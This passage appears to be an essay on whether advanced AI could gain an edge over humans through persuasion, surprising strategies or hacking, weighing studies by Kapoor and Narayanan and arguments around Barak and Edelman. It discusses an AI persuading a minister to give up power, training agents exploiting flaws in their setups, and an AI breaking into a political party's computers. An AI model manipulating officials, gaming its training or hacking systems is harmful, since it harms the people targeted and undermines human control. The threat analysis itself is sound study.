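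Persuasion is easier to test than politics, but the tests leave out persuasion against strong self-interest. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study in which some participants only said whether they believed a claim, and others gave a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so the donations are poor evidence about whether an AI could persuade a minister to give up power. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted only that AI would fail to persuade people against their self-interest, so an AI that changes people's opinions about a tax does not refute their prediction.

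Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and give the examples of getting a child to give up a toy or a dog to give up a bone. One commenter replied that people are much better than other dogs at getting the bone, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. Another pointed out that nobody can persuade a rock, so the limit may lie in how simple the listener is. Both replies make it likely that a better persuader than any human is possible, but neither commenter said how much better. Trust matters too, and a third commenter thought that people with AI advisers might beat an AI acting alone because others would find them less dangerous to deal with.

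### Where surprises are likely first

Surprises like AlphaZero's are most likely where a system can try ideas privately on an accurate copy of the target and check automatically which ones worked. Of the three contests, finding software flaws meets these conditions most clearly, and some engineering and scheduling problems inside businesses also meet them. In these areas we should expect methods that experts had dismissed or never considered, and the fact that no person has thought of a method should not reassure us.

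A developer could try to create the same conditions elsewhere by simulating voters or customers, but the system might learn to exploit the simulation's faults. The hide-and-seek agents pushed ramps through walls, and the chess puzzle generator learned to add pointless checks, because their training setups rewarded those tricks. A campaign that worked on simulated voters might likewise fail with real ones, and testing it on real voters would be slow and public.

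For most of business and politics, then, the game results aren't evidence for or against an AI finding a surprising strategy. A language model might find an unexpected political strategy in history books or by combining ideas from distant fields, but AlphaZero's results don't show how well that would work.

The contests are also connected. Another commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay argued that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would choose short plans in which it did have an advantage, such as breaking into computers. Even if no AI could out-argue a political party, one might still break into the computers that hold the party's plans, money and members' names.
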